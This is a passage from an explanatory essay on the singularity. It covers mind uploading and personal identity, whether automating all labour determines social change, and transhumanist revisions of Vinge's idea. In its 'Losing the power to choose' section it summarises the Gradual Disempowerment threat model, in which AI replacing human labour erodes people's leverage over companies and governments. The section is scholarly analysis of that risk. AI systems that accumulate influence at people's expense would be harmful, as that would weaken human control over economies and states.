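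Chalmers prefers a reply based on the philosopher Derek Parfit's work. In one thought experiment, surgeons put the two halves of someone's brain into two bodies, and both halves work well. The original person can't be identical to both, but it seems wrong to call the operation simply a death. Parfit concluded that psychological continuity is what matters, not identity. This continuity consists of the links of memory, character and intention between earlier and later selves, and one person can have such links to two successors. On this view, Dave gets what matters from DigiDave whether or not BioDave lives.

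Chalmers calls this the optimist's best reply, but it is hard to believe from BioDave's position. It implies that he should find being killed painlessly the next day almost as good as living on, since DigiDave would carry on with nearly all his memories and plans, and few people in his place would agree.

### Replacing a brain piece by piece

In 1988 Moravec described a slower method, which The New Atlantis recounts. A robot surgeon probes a few neurons at a time and builds a computer model of them, until the model predicts exactly when they will fire. The surgeon then lets the model's signals override the neurons' own and moves on to the next few.

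In Chalmers's version, doctors replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that do the same job, so after 100 months no neurons are left. It seems hard to deny that Dave survives the first month. If replacing 1% killed him, we could ask the same question about smaller and smaller pieces until losing a single neuron had to be fatal, yet people lose neurons all the time and survive. And if each month's Dave is the same person as the previous month's, the Dave of month 100 is the original Dave.

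Dave would also notice nothing. The new parts send the same signals as the old ones, so he goes on saying that he feels fine. Chalmers thinks his experience would stay intact too. The alternatives are that it vanishes when one tiny part changes, or that it fades while Dave insists that everything looks as bright as ever. In 1992, Searle imagined a patient who is going blind and, to his horror, hears his own voice say that he can see. Chalmers answers that the patient's remaining neurons are receiving their usual signals and behaving as usual, so nothing in his brain would correspond to his horror. This makes Searle's version implausible, but Dave's reassurances are no evidence either way, because he would give them in every case.

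A long series of harmless steps can add up to a fatal change. Conscious Entities' *Downloading Hauskeller* describes someone overlaying a portrait, one line of pixels at a time, with a picture of the sitter's identical twin. Nobody can say when it stops being a picture of the sitter, but by the end it shows the twin. This shows that a change can matter even if nobody can detect it or say when it happened. It doesn't show that Dave dies, because the new pixels come from a picture of someone else, whereas Dave's new circuits take over the work of his neurons.

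The speed of replacement causes more trouble. If Dave survives replacement over 100 months, Chalmers sees no reason in principle why he shouldn't survive it over a few hours, minutes or even seconds. The limit is replacing the whole brain at once, which is hard to tell apart from destroying it and starting a copy. Keith Wiley and Randal Koene argue on similar grounds that there is no relevant difference between gradual replacement and scanning, so anyone who accepts one should accept the other.

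Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, rejects this inference. A tree can exchange all its cells over the years, but if all of them vanished and new ones appeared in their place, it would be a new tree. Weber's explanation is that a lasting object causes its own later states, through parts that already belong to it. He illustrates this with an object of 100 parts in which a new part takes three units of time to become an established one:

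- If one part changes per unit of time, 97 of the 100 parts at work at any moment are established.
- If five change, 85 are established.
- If ten change, 70 are.
- If all 100 change at once, none are, and the old object has no established parts through which to cause what comes next.

The result depends on how long a silicon neuron takes to become an established part of a brain, which nobody knows. If it takes a second, replacing a brain over an hour leaves only about 0.03% of its neurons not yet established at any moment, so the replacement is very gradual. If it takes a month, even Chalmers's schedule of 100 months leaves 1% not yet established. At some speeds, it would also be unclear whether Dave survives. Weber accepts this, since the same is true of trees, and he seems right that a blurred boundary between two clear cases doesn't make them equivalent.

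Weber's argument also assumes that a person survives only if they keep the same "mental hardware", the physical thing that supports their mental life. Many philosophers agree, but others hold that any reliable causal link between earlier and later mental states is enough, and a good scan provides one. Weber does show that it is reasonable to prefer gradual uploading, which is all he claims.

Chalmers has a different reason for preferring it. If Dave stays awake throughout, a single stream of consciousness connects the man at the start to the man at the end, and Chalmers considers this an extremely strong basis for saying that Dave survives. But people can evidently survive without an unbroken stream. The essay *Killed by Bad Philosophy* describes a kind of brain surgery in which surgeons cool the patient until all patterned activity in the brain stops, for up to an hour. The patients who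 wake up are surely the people who went to sleep. This supports Kurzweil's view a little, because it shows that preserving a person's structure can be enough for them to survive a gap in activity. But the same brain restarts, so the operation doesn't show that a person could survive having their structure moved to a different one.

### Simulated minds and programs

Like Searle, Pigliucci doubts that a simulated mind would be a mind, since simulated rain isn't wet. Chalmers replies that some simulated things are real. A simulated computer, for example, is a computer, because being one depends only on how the parts affect one another. He thinks the same is true of consciousness.

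Pigliucci's comparison is weaker against gradual replacement. A silicon neuron inside a living brain has to pass real signals to its neighbours, just as an artificial heart has to pump real blood. His better point is that we don't know whether silicon could do a neuron's job, since neurons also grow, form new connections and respond to chemicals. The philosopher John Danaher, writing for IEET, an institute that studies emerging technologies, agrees and adds that doctors can check from outside whether an artificial heart works, but they can't check consciousness that way. Danaher thinks Pigliucci's argument about survival is misdirected, because it attacks scanning and never addresses gradual replacement.

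Some critics suspect that people who believe minds can be uploaded have reintroduced the idea of a soul. The New Atlantis compares them to a voodoo priest who imprisons a soul in a doll. The comparison is unfair as it stands, because something can move between objects without being a soul. A song can move from a record to a tape because it is an arrangement that many objects can carry.

Schneider objects to Kurzweil's view, which she calls "patternism". An essay in Nautilus traces patternism to computationalism, which treats the mind as a program. Schneider replies that a program is abstract, like an equation, so unlike a person, it has no location and can't cause anything. She concludes that even if the brain is a computer, the person can't be the program.

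Kurzweil could say instead that a person is a particular running of the program. That avoids Schneider's objection but loses the appeal of uploading, because two computers running one program are two separate runnings, and starting the second does not keep the first from ending. Goldwater raises the same dilemma in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, arguing that a mind could be uploaded only if it were an abstract object, in which case a person could have as many instances as a book has copies. Walker, in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, accepts that the particular instance is lost but argues that saving the type may still be worth it. He is clearly right for some purposes, since an upload could finish Dave's novel and look after his children, though Dave may have wanted to be there himself to see these things happen.

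Chalmers thinks critics are too strict about how objects can move. A university can move to another town by decree, without passing through the places in between, and remain the same university. This is a good counterexample to any general rule that objects must travel continuously. However, people partly decide where a university is, and they probably can't decide whether Dave has died.

### Leaving the body behind

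Uploading also conflicts with theories that the mind depends on the whole body. *Mind-upload. The ultimate challenge to the embodied mind theory* (2017) contrasts the assumption that a mind can move to a digital device as encoded information with the view that having a body is part of having a mind. If the body matters only because it supplies the brain with signals, engineers could give the upload a robot body or a simulated one. Chalmers makes this reply about AI in general, where it seems adequate.

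A standard artificial body might let an upload think perfectly well, but it is less adequate for preserving a particular person, such as Dave. The upload might lack his appetites, his bad back and the way his pulse races before he speaks in public. People survive paralysis and heart transplants, so none of these features seems essential on its own. But nobody has lost all of them at once, and a scan of the brain alone would leave them out.

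On another view, a person is simply a human animal. Weber notes that someone who holds this view can accept gradual replacement of the brain while the rest of the body lives, because an animal with a silicon brain may still be the same animal. The view poses a problem for Kurzweil's more ambitious plans, in which the mind moves to a computer and the animal dies.

### Taking the risk

Philosophers are divided. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38% thought a person would survive a teleporter that destroys them and rebuilds them from new matter, and 31% thought they would die. In the 2020 survey, about 27% thought a person would survive having their brain replaced with a digital emulation, and 54% thought they would die. Although it doesn't prove the point, that majority gives anyone considering destructive uploading a reason to hesitate.

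Chalmers leans towards optimism about scanning, but he is "genuinely unsure" and says he would hesitate to undergo it. He is reasonably confident about gradual uploading and would happily choose it over an increasingly slow biological life. He also predicts that once people have partly uploaded friends and relatives, the belief that the process kills will seem faintly ridiculous. He may be right about opinion, but that isn't evidence of survival, since the friends would behave the same way if the pessimists were right.

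Nicholas Agar goes further, arguing, according to a review in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, that uploading will always be irrational because we can never completely rule out that it kills us. This is too strong as a general rule, since it would also forbid surgery. If only years of life counted, someone with 40 years left who expected 1,000 as an upload should accept any chance of survival above 4%. But surgeons can find out how many patients survive, whereas an upload would say "it worked" whether or not the original person had died, so no number of earlier cases would make the odds clearer. That is a strong reason for a healthy person to wait, though a dying person has much less to lose.

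The question may also have no deep answer. In his reply to the symposium, Chalmers says he has some sympathy for the view that there are only various relations between earlier and later selves, none of which is the real one. If so, ordinary life provides no deeper kind of survival that uploading would lack, and people aren't mistaken to care about their uploads as they do about their future selves. This view removes much of the fear of uploading, but also the promise of immortality in the sense most people want.

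None of these answers affects the intelligence explosion. If an engineer dies in the scanner but her upload designs chips as well as she did, Good's loop can proceed with the upload, or with a thousand copies of it, whether or not any of them is her. Schneider, who regards uploading as suicide, told Naff in *Mind & Self in the Transhumanist Age* that an AI system could quickly become more intellectually powerful than we are. If she is right about both, machines could go on improving after the people who uploaded to keep up with them had died.

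## Would automating all labour decide how society changes?

Machines could beat people at every job without settling who owns them, who gets what they make or whether anyone buys them. Writers on the singularity often reason directly from what machines will be able to do to how people will live. They argue that once machines can do every job, human work will end and society will rearrange itself around the machines. This reasoning relies on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to it.

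### What slows robots down

In *Robots and AI at work*, Upchurch (2018), a professor of employment relations, objects to the idea of "runaway" change because it implies that technology acts by itself. He argues that people design machines, shape their use and sometimes resist them. He expects change to come in spurts rather than in one unstoppable acceleration.

In a chapter from the same year, *Deep Automation and the World of Work*, Upchurch and Moore point out that an employer who already owns working machines will often keep them running for as long as possible, and will buy a robot only if it cuts costs enough to repay the investment. In China's industrial districts, wages rose while robots got cheaper, so robots paid for themselves sooner. Driverless cars have to wait for rules on insurance and liability. Robots also need human supervision. Sabine Pfeiffer found that in German car plants,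 a worker in charge of eight welding and handling robots stepped in 20 to 30 times a shift to prevent breakdowns.

Workers also resist new machines. In 1986 Rupert Murdoch moved his British newspapers to a computerised plant at Wapping in east London and dismissed 5,500 people who went on strike against the move. The strikers lost, as had the dockers who struck against container shipping in the 1970s. Upchurch and Moore admit that resistance often fails to stop a technology. Their examples are better evidence that conflict affects when and on whose terms a machine is introduced than that it decides whether the machine is introduced.

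Courts also influence how society changes. Upchurch and Moore mention a 2016 ruling that Uber's British drivers were workers with employment rights, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2021. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that Deliveroo's couriers had no employment relationship with the company, so Upchurch and Moore are wrong to say that the couriers won employee status by striking. Both companies use an app to assign short jobs, but the courts reached opposite results, largely because the contracts differed.

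Some of the technical arguments in the chapter are weak. Upchurch and Moore take Turing's proof about which programs eventually stop to mean that a machine may never know when it has the right answer and so may never stop computing. The proof doesn't imply this, since a chess program can move when its time runs out. Their claim that robots can't transfer what they learn from one task to another is out of date.

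Their argument from the history of forecasts is stronger. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University suggested that almost half of American jobs might be at risk within about two decades. Upchurch compares such predictions with earlier ones, made in the 1920s and 1930s, the 1950s, the 1970s and the 1990s, that proved wrong. Many of those forecasters expected computers to raise productivity so much that people would hardly need to work. He says productivity declined instead, but the chapter's figures show that it kept growing, only more slowly. It rose by just over 4% a year in advanced economies between 1960 and 1980, about 2% a year over the next two decades, and 1% or less after 2000.

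Upchurch and Moore also cite the economist William Nordhaus, who in 2015 tested whether economic data showed signs of an approaching singularity. Five of his seven tests were negative, and the other two suggested it was at least a century away. The tests were a sensible check on the thesis, but they relied on trends from a time when AI did almost no research. If Good's loop has only recently begun to matter, older data could not have shown it.

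### Free goods and the end of capitalism

The British journalist Paul Mason is hopeful about automation in *PostCapitalism* (2015). A song or a program costs a lot to make but almost nothing to copy. As information makes up more of what people buy, and machines do more of the work of making the rest, Mason expects many goods to become free and shared, until another system replaces capitalism.

Upchurch (2016) disputes this in *Into the digital void?*, arguing that digital industries have become highly concentrated, with companies such as Google and Microsoft buying up smaller rivals, and that the laws on sharing information favour corporate interests. Cheap copying doesn't by itself make anything free either. Copyright law, for example, lets a studio charge for a film that costs almost nothing to stream. Thompson, in *Post-Work Politics*, makes a similar criticism of Mason and other writers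 on the left, saying that they treat a society without work as inevitable as well as desirable.

Upchurch and Moore draw another objection from Marx's labour theory of value, which holds that only human labour creates new value and that machines merely pass on the value that went into making them. A firm that replaces workers with machines may gain an advantage over its rivals, but once they all do it, profits across the economy tend to fall. With no workers there would be no profit, so capitalism would collapse on the way to full automation.

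Most economists reject the labour theory of value, and the prediction is doubtful without it. A company with no employees could still profit from owning something scarce, such as land, a patent or the best AI system. Upchurch's argument about costs, courts and conflict doesn't depend on the theory and is stronger without it.

### Technology as a social arrangement

Upchurch borrows from two critics of determinism. The sociologist Judy Wajcman describes technology as "a sociomaterial ensemble of humans, machines, infrastructures and everyday practices". On her view, a self-driving taxi includes the car and its software, along with the roads, the insurers, the people who rescue it when it gets stuck, and passengers willing to get in.

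The historian Thomas Hughes preferred "momentum" to the idea that technology is autonomous. People can shape a new technology fairly easily, but changing course gets harder as it grows and acquires expensive equipment, trained staff and companies with an interest in keeping it going. Hughes's history of electricity shows how much choice people can have at the start. Before the First World War, engineers in Chicago, Berlin and London knew the same physics, but the three cities organised their electricity supply differently. One company dominated in Chicago and another in Berlin, while London had more than sixty utilities because local authorities there resisted a single network.

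Momentum is a better description than either extreme because it explains why technologies can feel unstoppable without assuming that they always were. It also suggests that changing course late may be difficult, since a society that has built its power stations, offices and army around AI may find AI as hard to remove as electricity is now.

### Five million robots

Upchurch and Moore used figures from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, to show how little robots had spread. The world had about 1.5 million industrial robots in 2014, compared with more than three billion workers. Even South Korea, which had the most robots relative to its workforce, had fewer than 500 for every 10,000 manufacturing workers.

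According to the International Federation of Robotics (2026), factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025 and had a record 5 million in total. That total is over three times the 2014 figure, which is growth of roughly 12% a year. South Korea now has 1,066 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, or about one for every nine. The world average is 152, or one for every 66.

Robots have therefore spread much faster than the chapter's tone suggests, but the growth has been steady. Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark* reports that the federation expects installations to rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, or about 7% a year. The differences between countries also support Upchurch. The table combines that article's installation figures with robot densities from the International Federation of Robotics' *Robot Density Highest in South Korea,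 Singapore and Germany* (2026).

| Country | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, 2025 | Installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 193 | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | 323 | 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 452 | 36,219 | −19% |
| Germany | 469 | 24,800 | −8% |

Manufacturers in all four countries can buy similar robots, yet Japanese firms installed a fifth fewer than the year before, while Chinese firms installed a fifth more. One year's change may reflect little more than orders from carmakers, but the fall in Japan can't be due to robots becoming less capable.

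The count also leaves out software, where AI has advanced most, because it covers only programmable mechanical arms and similar machines. A company can give ten thousand office workers a language model in an afternoon without building or rewiring anything, so evidence about robot arms is a poor guide to how quickly office work might change.

### A plant with 100 workers

An example shows the difference between what a machine does and what people decide to do with it. A plant employs 100 people for 40 hours a week each. Each worker makes one unit an hour and earns £20 an hour, so the plant makes 4,000 units a week at a labour cost of £20 per unit. A new machine then doubles output per hour.

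| Decision | Workers | Hours each | Units a week | Weekly pay | Labour cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | 100 | 40 | 4,000 | £800 | £20 |
| Dismiss half the workers | 50 | 40 | 4,000 | £800 | £10 |
| Halve everyone's hours | 100 | 20 | 4,000 | £800 | £20 |
| Double production | 100 | 40 | 8,000 | £800 | £10 |

The machine is compatible with all three decisions, but the owner may not be free to choose among them. If rival plants dismiss half their workers and cut prices, a plant that halves hours at full pay will have twice their labour cost and may go out of business. Doubling production works only if someone buys the extra 4,000 units. Competition can therefore cause much of what determinists attribute to technology. A government could change the outcome by limiting working hours at every plant, although foreign competitors might still undercut them.

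Upchurch and Moore report that average working hours in rich countries fell considerably between 1950 and about 1980, then stopped falling and in many countries rose, even as computers spread. Employers and workers can evidently take part of the gain from better machines as free time, but the machines don't guarantee that they will.

If half of 100 workers go, the remaining 50 don't necessarily lose power. Each now accounts for 80 units a week instead of 40, so each striker stops twice as much production. For example, containers greatly reduced the number of people needed to unload a ship, but when about 45,000 dockworkers on the US east and Gulf coasts stopped work for three days in October 2024, they won a 62% pay rise over six years. Their next contract also kept limits on automation.

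Now suppose the plant needs no workers. It might make 8,000 units a week, but nobody inside can strike or refuse an order. The owners, the government that can tax them, and customers with money to spend still have choices. Former workers have a say only as voters, customers or shareholders. Going from 50 workers to none is therefore different from going from 100 to 50, and we can learn little about it from examples of workers resisting past machines.

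### The case that nobody has a choice

Mechanize, an American company, wants to bring this about. According to Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, it launched in April 2025 with the aim of automating all work. It builds simulated workplaces for training AI agents. Its founders don't think the decision is really theirs. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue as follows:

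1. Each invention depends on earlier ones, and people usually make it soon after it becomes possible. In 1886 Charles Hall in America and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to produce aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day.
2. Societies with no contact often reach similar solutions. The Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, currency, tax officials and professional armies.
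3. Countries can give up a technology that has good substitutes, as America nearly did with nuclear power. They can't give up one that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, which is why many countries built nuclear weapons.
4. AI that fully replaces workers offers such an advantage. A better vacuum cleaner still needs someone to push it, but a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.
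5. Countries that refuse such AI will fall far behind, so full automation will come whatever anyone decides.

Barnett and colleagues accept that governments can delay a technology or regulate its use. They also think full automation is desirable, because it could bring new medicines, longer lives and great wealth.

The telephone example shows that removing one inventor often makes little difference. It doesn't show that nobody could have stopped both Bell and Gray, since nobody tried. The examples also leave out inventions that people could have made centuries earlier but didn't, because two people can claim an invention only if it was made. The third step is much stronger. A government that expects its rivals to use AI in weapons or industry has a powerful reason to use it too, even if it would prefer that nobody did.

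Drago, who runs a company that builds AI for individual users, answers the essay point by point in *Technocalvinism* (2025). The title refers to John Calvin's belief that God has already decided who will be saved. Drago notes that people in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but never used carts, even though slaves carried loads they could have pushed in carts. Solar power was uneconomic for decades, but governments and investors who disliked the alternative deliberately sped up its development by paying for it until it became competitive.

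Drago also says the essay can't be tested, because Mechanize can say that any technology people give up didn't offer a decisive advantage and that any they adopt did. He asks why a company that believes its product is inevitable needs to recruit engineers. Few people can do this work, so he thinks it matters what they choose to build. He wants them to build AI that helps people do their jobs, and he expects a large market for it because people will pay to remain employable.

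Drago's point about recruitment shows less than he suggests. Someone may think a railway is bound to come and still want to be the one who builds it, and Barnett and colleagues say openly that the remaining choice is whether to hasten the result. Drago's wheel example has a similar limit, because societies have more freedom to reject a technology in isolation than in competition. The Aztecs managed without carts while they had no rivals who used them, but they had no time to catch up when the Spanish arrived with steel, guns and horses.

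Solar power is Drago's best example, but it fits Mechanize's third step equally well, because solar panels and coal both produce electricity and people can buy whichever is cheaper. AI that helps workers can replace AI that works without them only if it remains about as cheap and as good, and Drago admits he can't guarantee that it will.

Even if Mechanize is right about what people will invent, that doesn't determine how they will live. Earlier in 2025, Barnett estimated about a one-in-three chance that wages would fall below what people need to survive within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within a century. Drago quotes a later post in which Mechanize says that people will still be fine because governments already redistribute a great deal of income and will continue to. This is a prediction about taxes and elections. Although the essay treats automation as fixed, its hopeful ending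 depends on political choices that are still open.

### Losing the power to choose

Those politics may depend on labour too. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because they need people. Employers need staff and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. These people will leave, strike or rebel if they are treated badly enough.

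If AI does the work, that pressure weakens. People may still vote and own things, but companies and governments lose much of their reason to keep them healthy, educated and content. The losses also reinforce one another. Companies that earn their money from AI can spend it lobbying for laws that favour AI, and governments that depend on taxes from those companies have reason to agree. For this to happen, managers and officials only need to keep choosing whatever works best. No machine has to rebel or even be much more intelligent than a person.

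Government finances give the argument some support. Taxes on individual income and payrolls bring in more than four-fifths of American federal revenue, and most of that comes from pay. Drago points to countries that depend on oil revenue, where rulers can fund the state without a productive population. In many of them, ordinary people have little power and poor public services. He adds that citizens in the better-run oil states could at least threaten the state, and that automated policing might remove that threat.

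Oil states are an imperfect comparison for a fully automated society. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can survive a change in where the state's money comes from. Pensioners also have great political influence, although they do no paid work. But no country has yet tried democracy with a population whose work nobody needs. Norway still needs its nurses, teachers and soldiers, and nearly every worker expects to become a pensioner, which gives workers a reason to protect pensioners' interests.

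*Gradual Disempowerment* therefore identifies a real risk without showing that it will happen. Its argument is also a kind of determinism, in which losing economic value leads to losing power unless people act against it. Unlike Mechanize, it holds that people have time to act while their labour still matters. They could, for example, secure part-ownership of AI companies while they can still strike for it. *Human agency at stake*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that this is what limits human agency.

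### How fast could it happen?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) think people will have plenty of time. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing a method, making useful products from it, and the slow process by which people and organisations change how they work. They compare AI to electric motors. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came decades later, when they put small motors on individual machines and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

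For similar reasons, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish intelligence from power, and think more and more human jobs will consist of supervising AI. In the plant example, the last workers would then be the ones who decide what the machines do.

Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts very rapid progress, replied with *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They pointed out that doctors, lawyers and officials had begun using language models without waiting for their institutions to redesign anything. Sufficiently capable AI might also need less adaptation than a motor, because a company that can hire a remote worker already knows much of what it needs to use an AI system that does the same job.

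That reply is convincing about the first use of AI but less so about replacing people. A doctor can ask a chatbot for a second opinion by changing one habit, but a hospital without doctors would need new laws, insurance and buildings. Later in 2025, members of the two groups published a list of points they agreed on, including that AI is a normal technology for now and that AI with the full range of human abilities would not be normal if it arrived soon. Much of their disagreement is therefore about when such systems will exist rather than how organisations work.

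### Transhumanist answers

Kurzweil expects automation to make people richer and governments to share out the gains. In 2018 he predicted that rich countries would have a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, in the early 2030s, and that the rest of the world would have one by the end of that decade. He thought people would live very well on it and would worry mainly about finding a purpose. By 2024 he was a little more cautious, telling *The Guardian* that the payments would start in the 2030s but would not be adequate at first.

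A basic income is affordable in principle. Paying $1,000 a month to about 270 million American adults would cost some $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of national income, and the share would fall if AI made the economy grow quickly. Getting the tax passed is harder than affording it, because the people who would pay it may by then need nothing from the people who would receive the money. Kurzweil forecasts the policy much as he forecasts the price of computing, although no trend in technology makes a legislature adopt it.

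Other transhumanists take politics more seriously. In *RAFT 2035* (2020), David Wood, who chairs the discussion group London Futurists, set a target that automation should remove the need for anyone to work for money. He presents this as a goal for a political programme that could fail. The sociologist James Hughes is closer to the critics. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), he argued that democratic governments should regulate new technologies for safety and make them available to everyone, because markets alone would give them to the rich. In 2014 he added that automation and longer lives would leave too few workers supporting too many other people, and that a basic income could hold such a society together. Hughes and Upchurch agree that people have to fight over who benefits from machines, though Hughes is much more hopeful about what the machines will do.

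Max More doubts that change will be as sudden as Vinge expected, and in a 2025 essay he describes economic, social and psychological factors that would slow it. He had argued in 1998 that superintelligent machines would still have to deal with companies and people that move more slowly. For example, a machine might design a new drug in an hour, but investors would still want a return, regulators would want trials, and some patients would refuse to take it.

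More comes from the free-market side of transhumanism, yet the brakes he describes resemble those described by Upchurch, a Marxist. Their agreement makes it harder to dismiss either view as merely political. But all these brakes work because machines need people to fund, approve or use them. They would slow the spread of a new medicine much more than they would slow AI research inside a single laboratory, where the owner is the investor, regulator and customer. If automated companies traded mainly with one another, the brakes would also weaken in the rest of the economy.

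Marxists also complain that futurists can imagine the end of work, and even of death, but not of private ownership. In *Automation and the Future of Work*, Benanav makes a version of this complaint about writers on automation in general. He says that Andrew Yang, who ran for US president on basic income, and the union leader Andy Stern are careful to assure readers that some form of capitalism will survive. On the far left, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams argue instead that only a socialist government could fulfil the promise of full automation.

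The complaint fits Kurzweil fairly well. He predicts changes to almost every part of human life, yet his basic income would not change who owns the machines. The complaint is less fair to Hughes, who has long called for a social-democratic state. Assuming that capitalism will continue may be a reasonable forecast, since many predictions of its end have failed. But this is an assumption about society, and evidence about computers cannot establish it. Mason assumes that capitalism will end, and the technology supports that assumption no better.

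### Firms, software and young workers in 2026

AI is spreading quickly among American firms, but most don't use it. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) and *AI and Employment* (Alex Tabarrok, August 2026) report results from a US Census survey. The share of firms using AI, measured with the same question each time, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, AI would take another 13 years to reach every firm.

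That is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's picture than to a sudden transformation. But the survey counts a firm the same way whether one employee drafts letters with a chatbot or software runs half the business. So it measures how widely AI has spread better than how much work AI does. It may also miss employees who use AI without telling their managers.

Programming is a better place to look for deep changes, because AI is so good at it. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that, in a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

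Activity rose by 180%, to 2.8 times its earlier level, while releases rose to only 1.3 times theirs. Someone still has to decide what to build, check the code and take responsibility when it fails, and writing code faster doesn't speed up any of this. Downloads are limited for a separate reason, the same one the plant faced when it doubled production, because people have only so much time for new apps. The gap between activity and releases could narrow as AI takes over testing and review, so it isn't necessarily permanent. But anyone who had measured only the code would have greatly overestimated the effect on the public.

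Mechanize's *How to fully automate software engineering* similarly concedes that although AI will soon write most lines of code, most programmers won't immediately lose their jobs. Compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions for a chip, already produce nearly all machine code, and programmers moved on to other work. Mechanize still expects AI to do that other work eventually.

The most worrying figures concern young people. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen report that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. Their first study, in 2025, found a gap of 13%. However, they see no sign that AI is displacing workers in general.

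AI is a plausible cause because beginners often do well-defined tasks that language models handle well, while older colleagues rely more on experience that nobody has written down. But at about the same time, interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back. An American tax change that year also made it more expensive to employ software developers. In their 2025 study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firm. This controls for shocks that hit all of a firm's employees equally, but not for those that make firms stop hiring beginners in particular, as companies often do when money is tight. If the gap keeps growing now that the pandemic hiring is long past, AI will become the more likely explanation.

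Even if AI is responsible for the fall in junior hiring, employers could have shortened everyone's working week or trained beginners to supervise the new systems. Many seem instead to have kept their experienced staff and advertised fewer junior jobs. This is milder than dismissing half a plant's workers, but harder to resist. The printers at Wapping could picket the gates, but graduates who were never hired can't go on strike.

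## How have transhumanist writers defended and revised the idea?

People who make forecasts about jobs and basic incomes assume that we can know something about life alongside superintelligence. Vinge seemed to deny this. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993) he wrote of "an opaque wall across the future", yet he also predicted that the human era would end soon after superhuman intelligence appeared. Critics call this a contradiction, because if no one can know what follows superintelligence, no one can know that the human era will end. Some of the people who pressed this objection hardest were transhumanists, and Vinge conceded part of the point to them.

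### Three claims in one

In 1998 Robin Hanson asked 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did, as he records in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. One of them was Nick Bostrom, who found three claims running together:

- Superintelligence will exist.
- Technology will at some point develop extremely fast.
- Nobody can know beforehand what the world will be like afterwards.

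Bostrom pointed out that the claim of unpredictability could be false even if the other two claims were true. He also thought it was a much stronger claim than it looks, because it implies that we could never overcome our ignorance. Nobody would then have a reason to build superintelligence in one way rather than another, since nobody could tell which way would turn out better. Bostrom thought that people could predict some things, for example that a superintelligence would spread through space at a good fraction of the speed of light, and that its designers' values would shape what it did there unless they made a serious mistake.

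Those predictions are uncertain, but others are safer. A superintelligence almost certainly won't send signals faster than light, because physics seems to forbid it. In his reply to the comments, Vinge accepted that some clear goals would remain out of reach, so he was already describing something beyond the point where prediction was supposed to fail.

People often say that we would understand superintelligences as little as insects understand us. In an email discussion preserved in posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), the programmer Hal Finney used the same comparison to argue that we might get a few simple things right about superintelligences while missing nearly everything they think. A butterfly has no idea what people are thinking, but it avoids large animals, which helps protect it from people who would catch it. Lice and cockroaches have thrived by living with us. The comparison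 is less comforting than Finney suggests, though, because insects acquired these behaviours through natural selection, as those with bad ones died over countless generations, whereas people would have to work out how to behave in advance.

Vinge settled on a milder claim, that superhuman intelligence would make progress "qualitatively less understandable". He admitted that he had no decisive argument for a stronger claim, although his intuition still favoured one. He also came to take seriously the idea that the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than ours, with unconscious processes supplying extraordinary intuition. We could partly understand such a mind, much as we understand a colleague with uncannily good hunches.

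Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, an email to the same group, accepted the milder claim and turned to timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that superhuman machines might exist in a billion years and that we can hardly imagine their world. Vinge expected the machines within decades and the unimaginable world within a few years after that, because he thought simulation speeds up change. He argued that natural selection has to test each design in the real world, that people can test plans in their heads thousands of times faster, and that computers will run such simulations faster still.

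Hanson replied that economic growth had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had then become vastly faster without much effect on growth. Finney answered that computers might have been too small a share of the world's thinking to affect growth. His answer was reasonable in 1998. METR's measurements at Anthropic now give it a little support, though they concern AI research and not the whole economy.

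Hanson finally gave up, complaining that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans." This is a little unfair, because Vinge had ranked the outcomes he expected. He thought a very sudden takeoff was most likely, and the next most likely outcome was no singularity at all, because engineers would never learn to manage complex software. But Hanson was right that Vinge offered little argument for the ranking. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge called the singularity "not at all a sure thing", though still the most likely future without a catastrophe.

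### A horizon instead of an infinity

In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, Kelly objected to Kurzweil's version, arguing that an exponential curve looks the same at every point, so no moment on it stands out as the singularity. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agreed about the curve but denied that he had ever needed a special point. He said the metaphor refers to the event horizon around a black hole, where density is finite but seeing in from outside is difficult. He argued that we can still use our intelligence to infer what is inside, and that we can make meaningful statements about life after the singularity in the same way.

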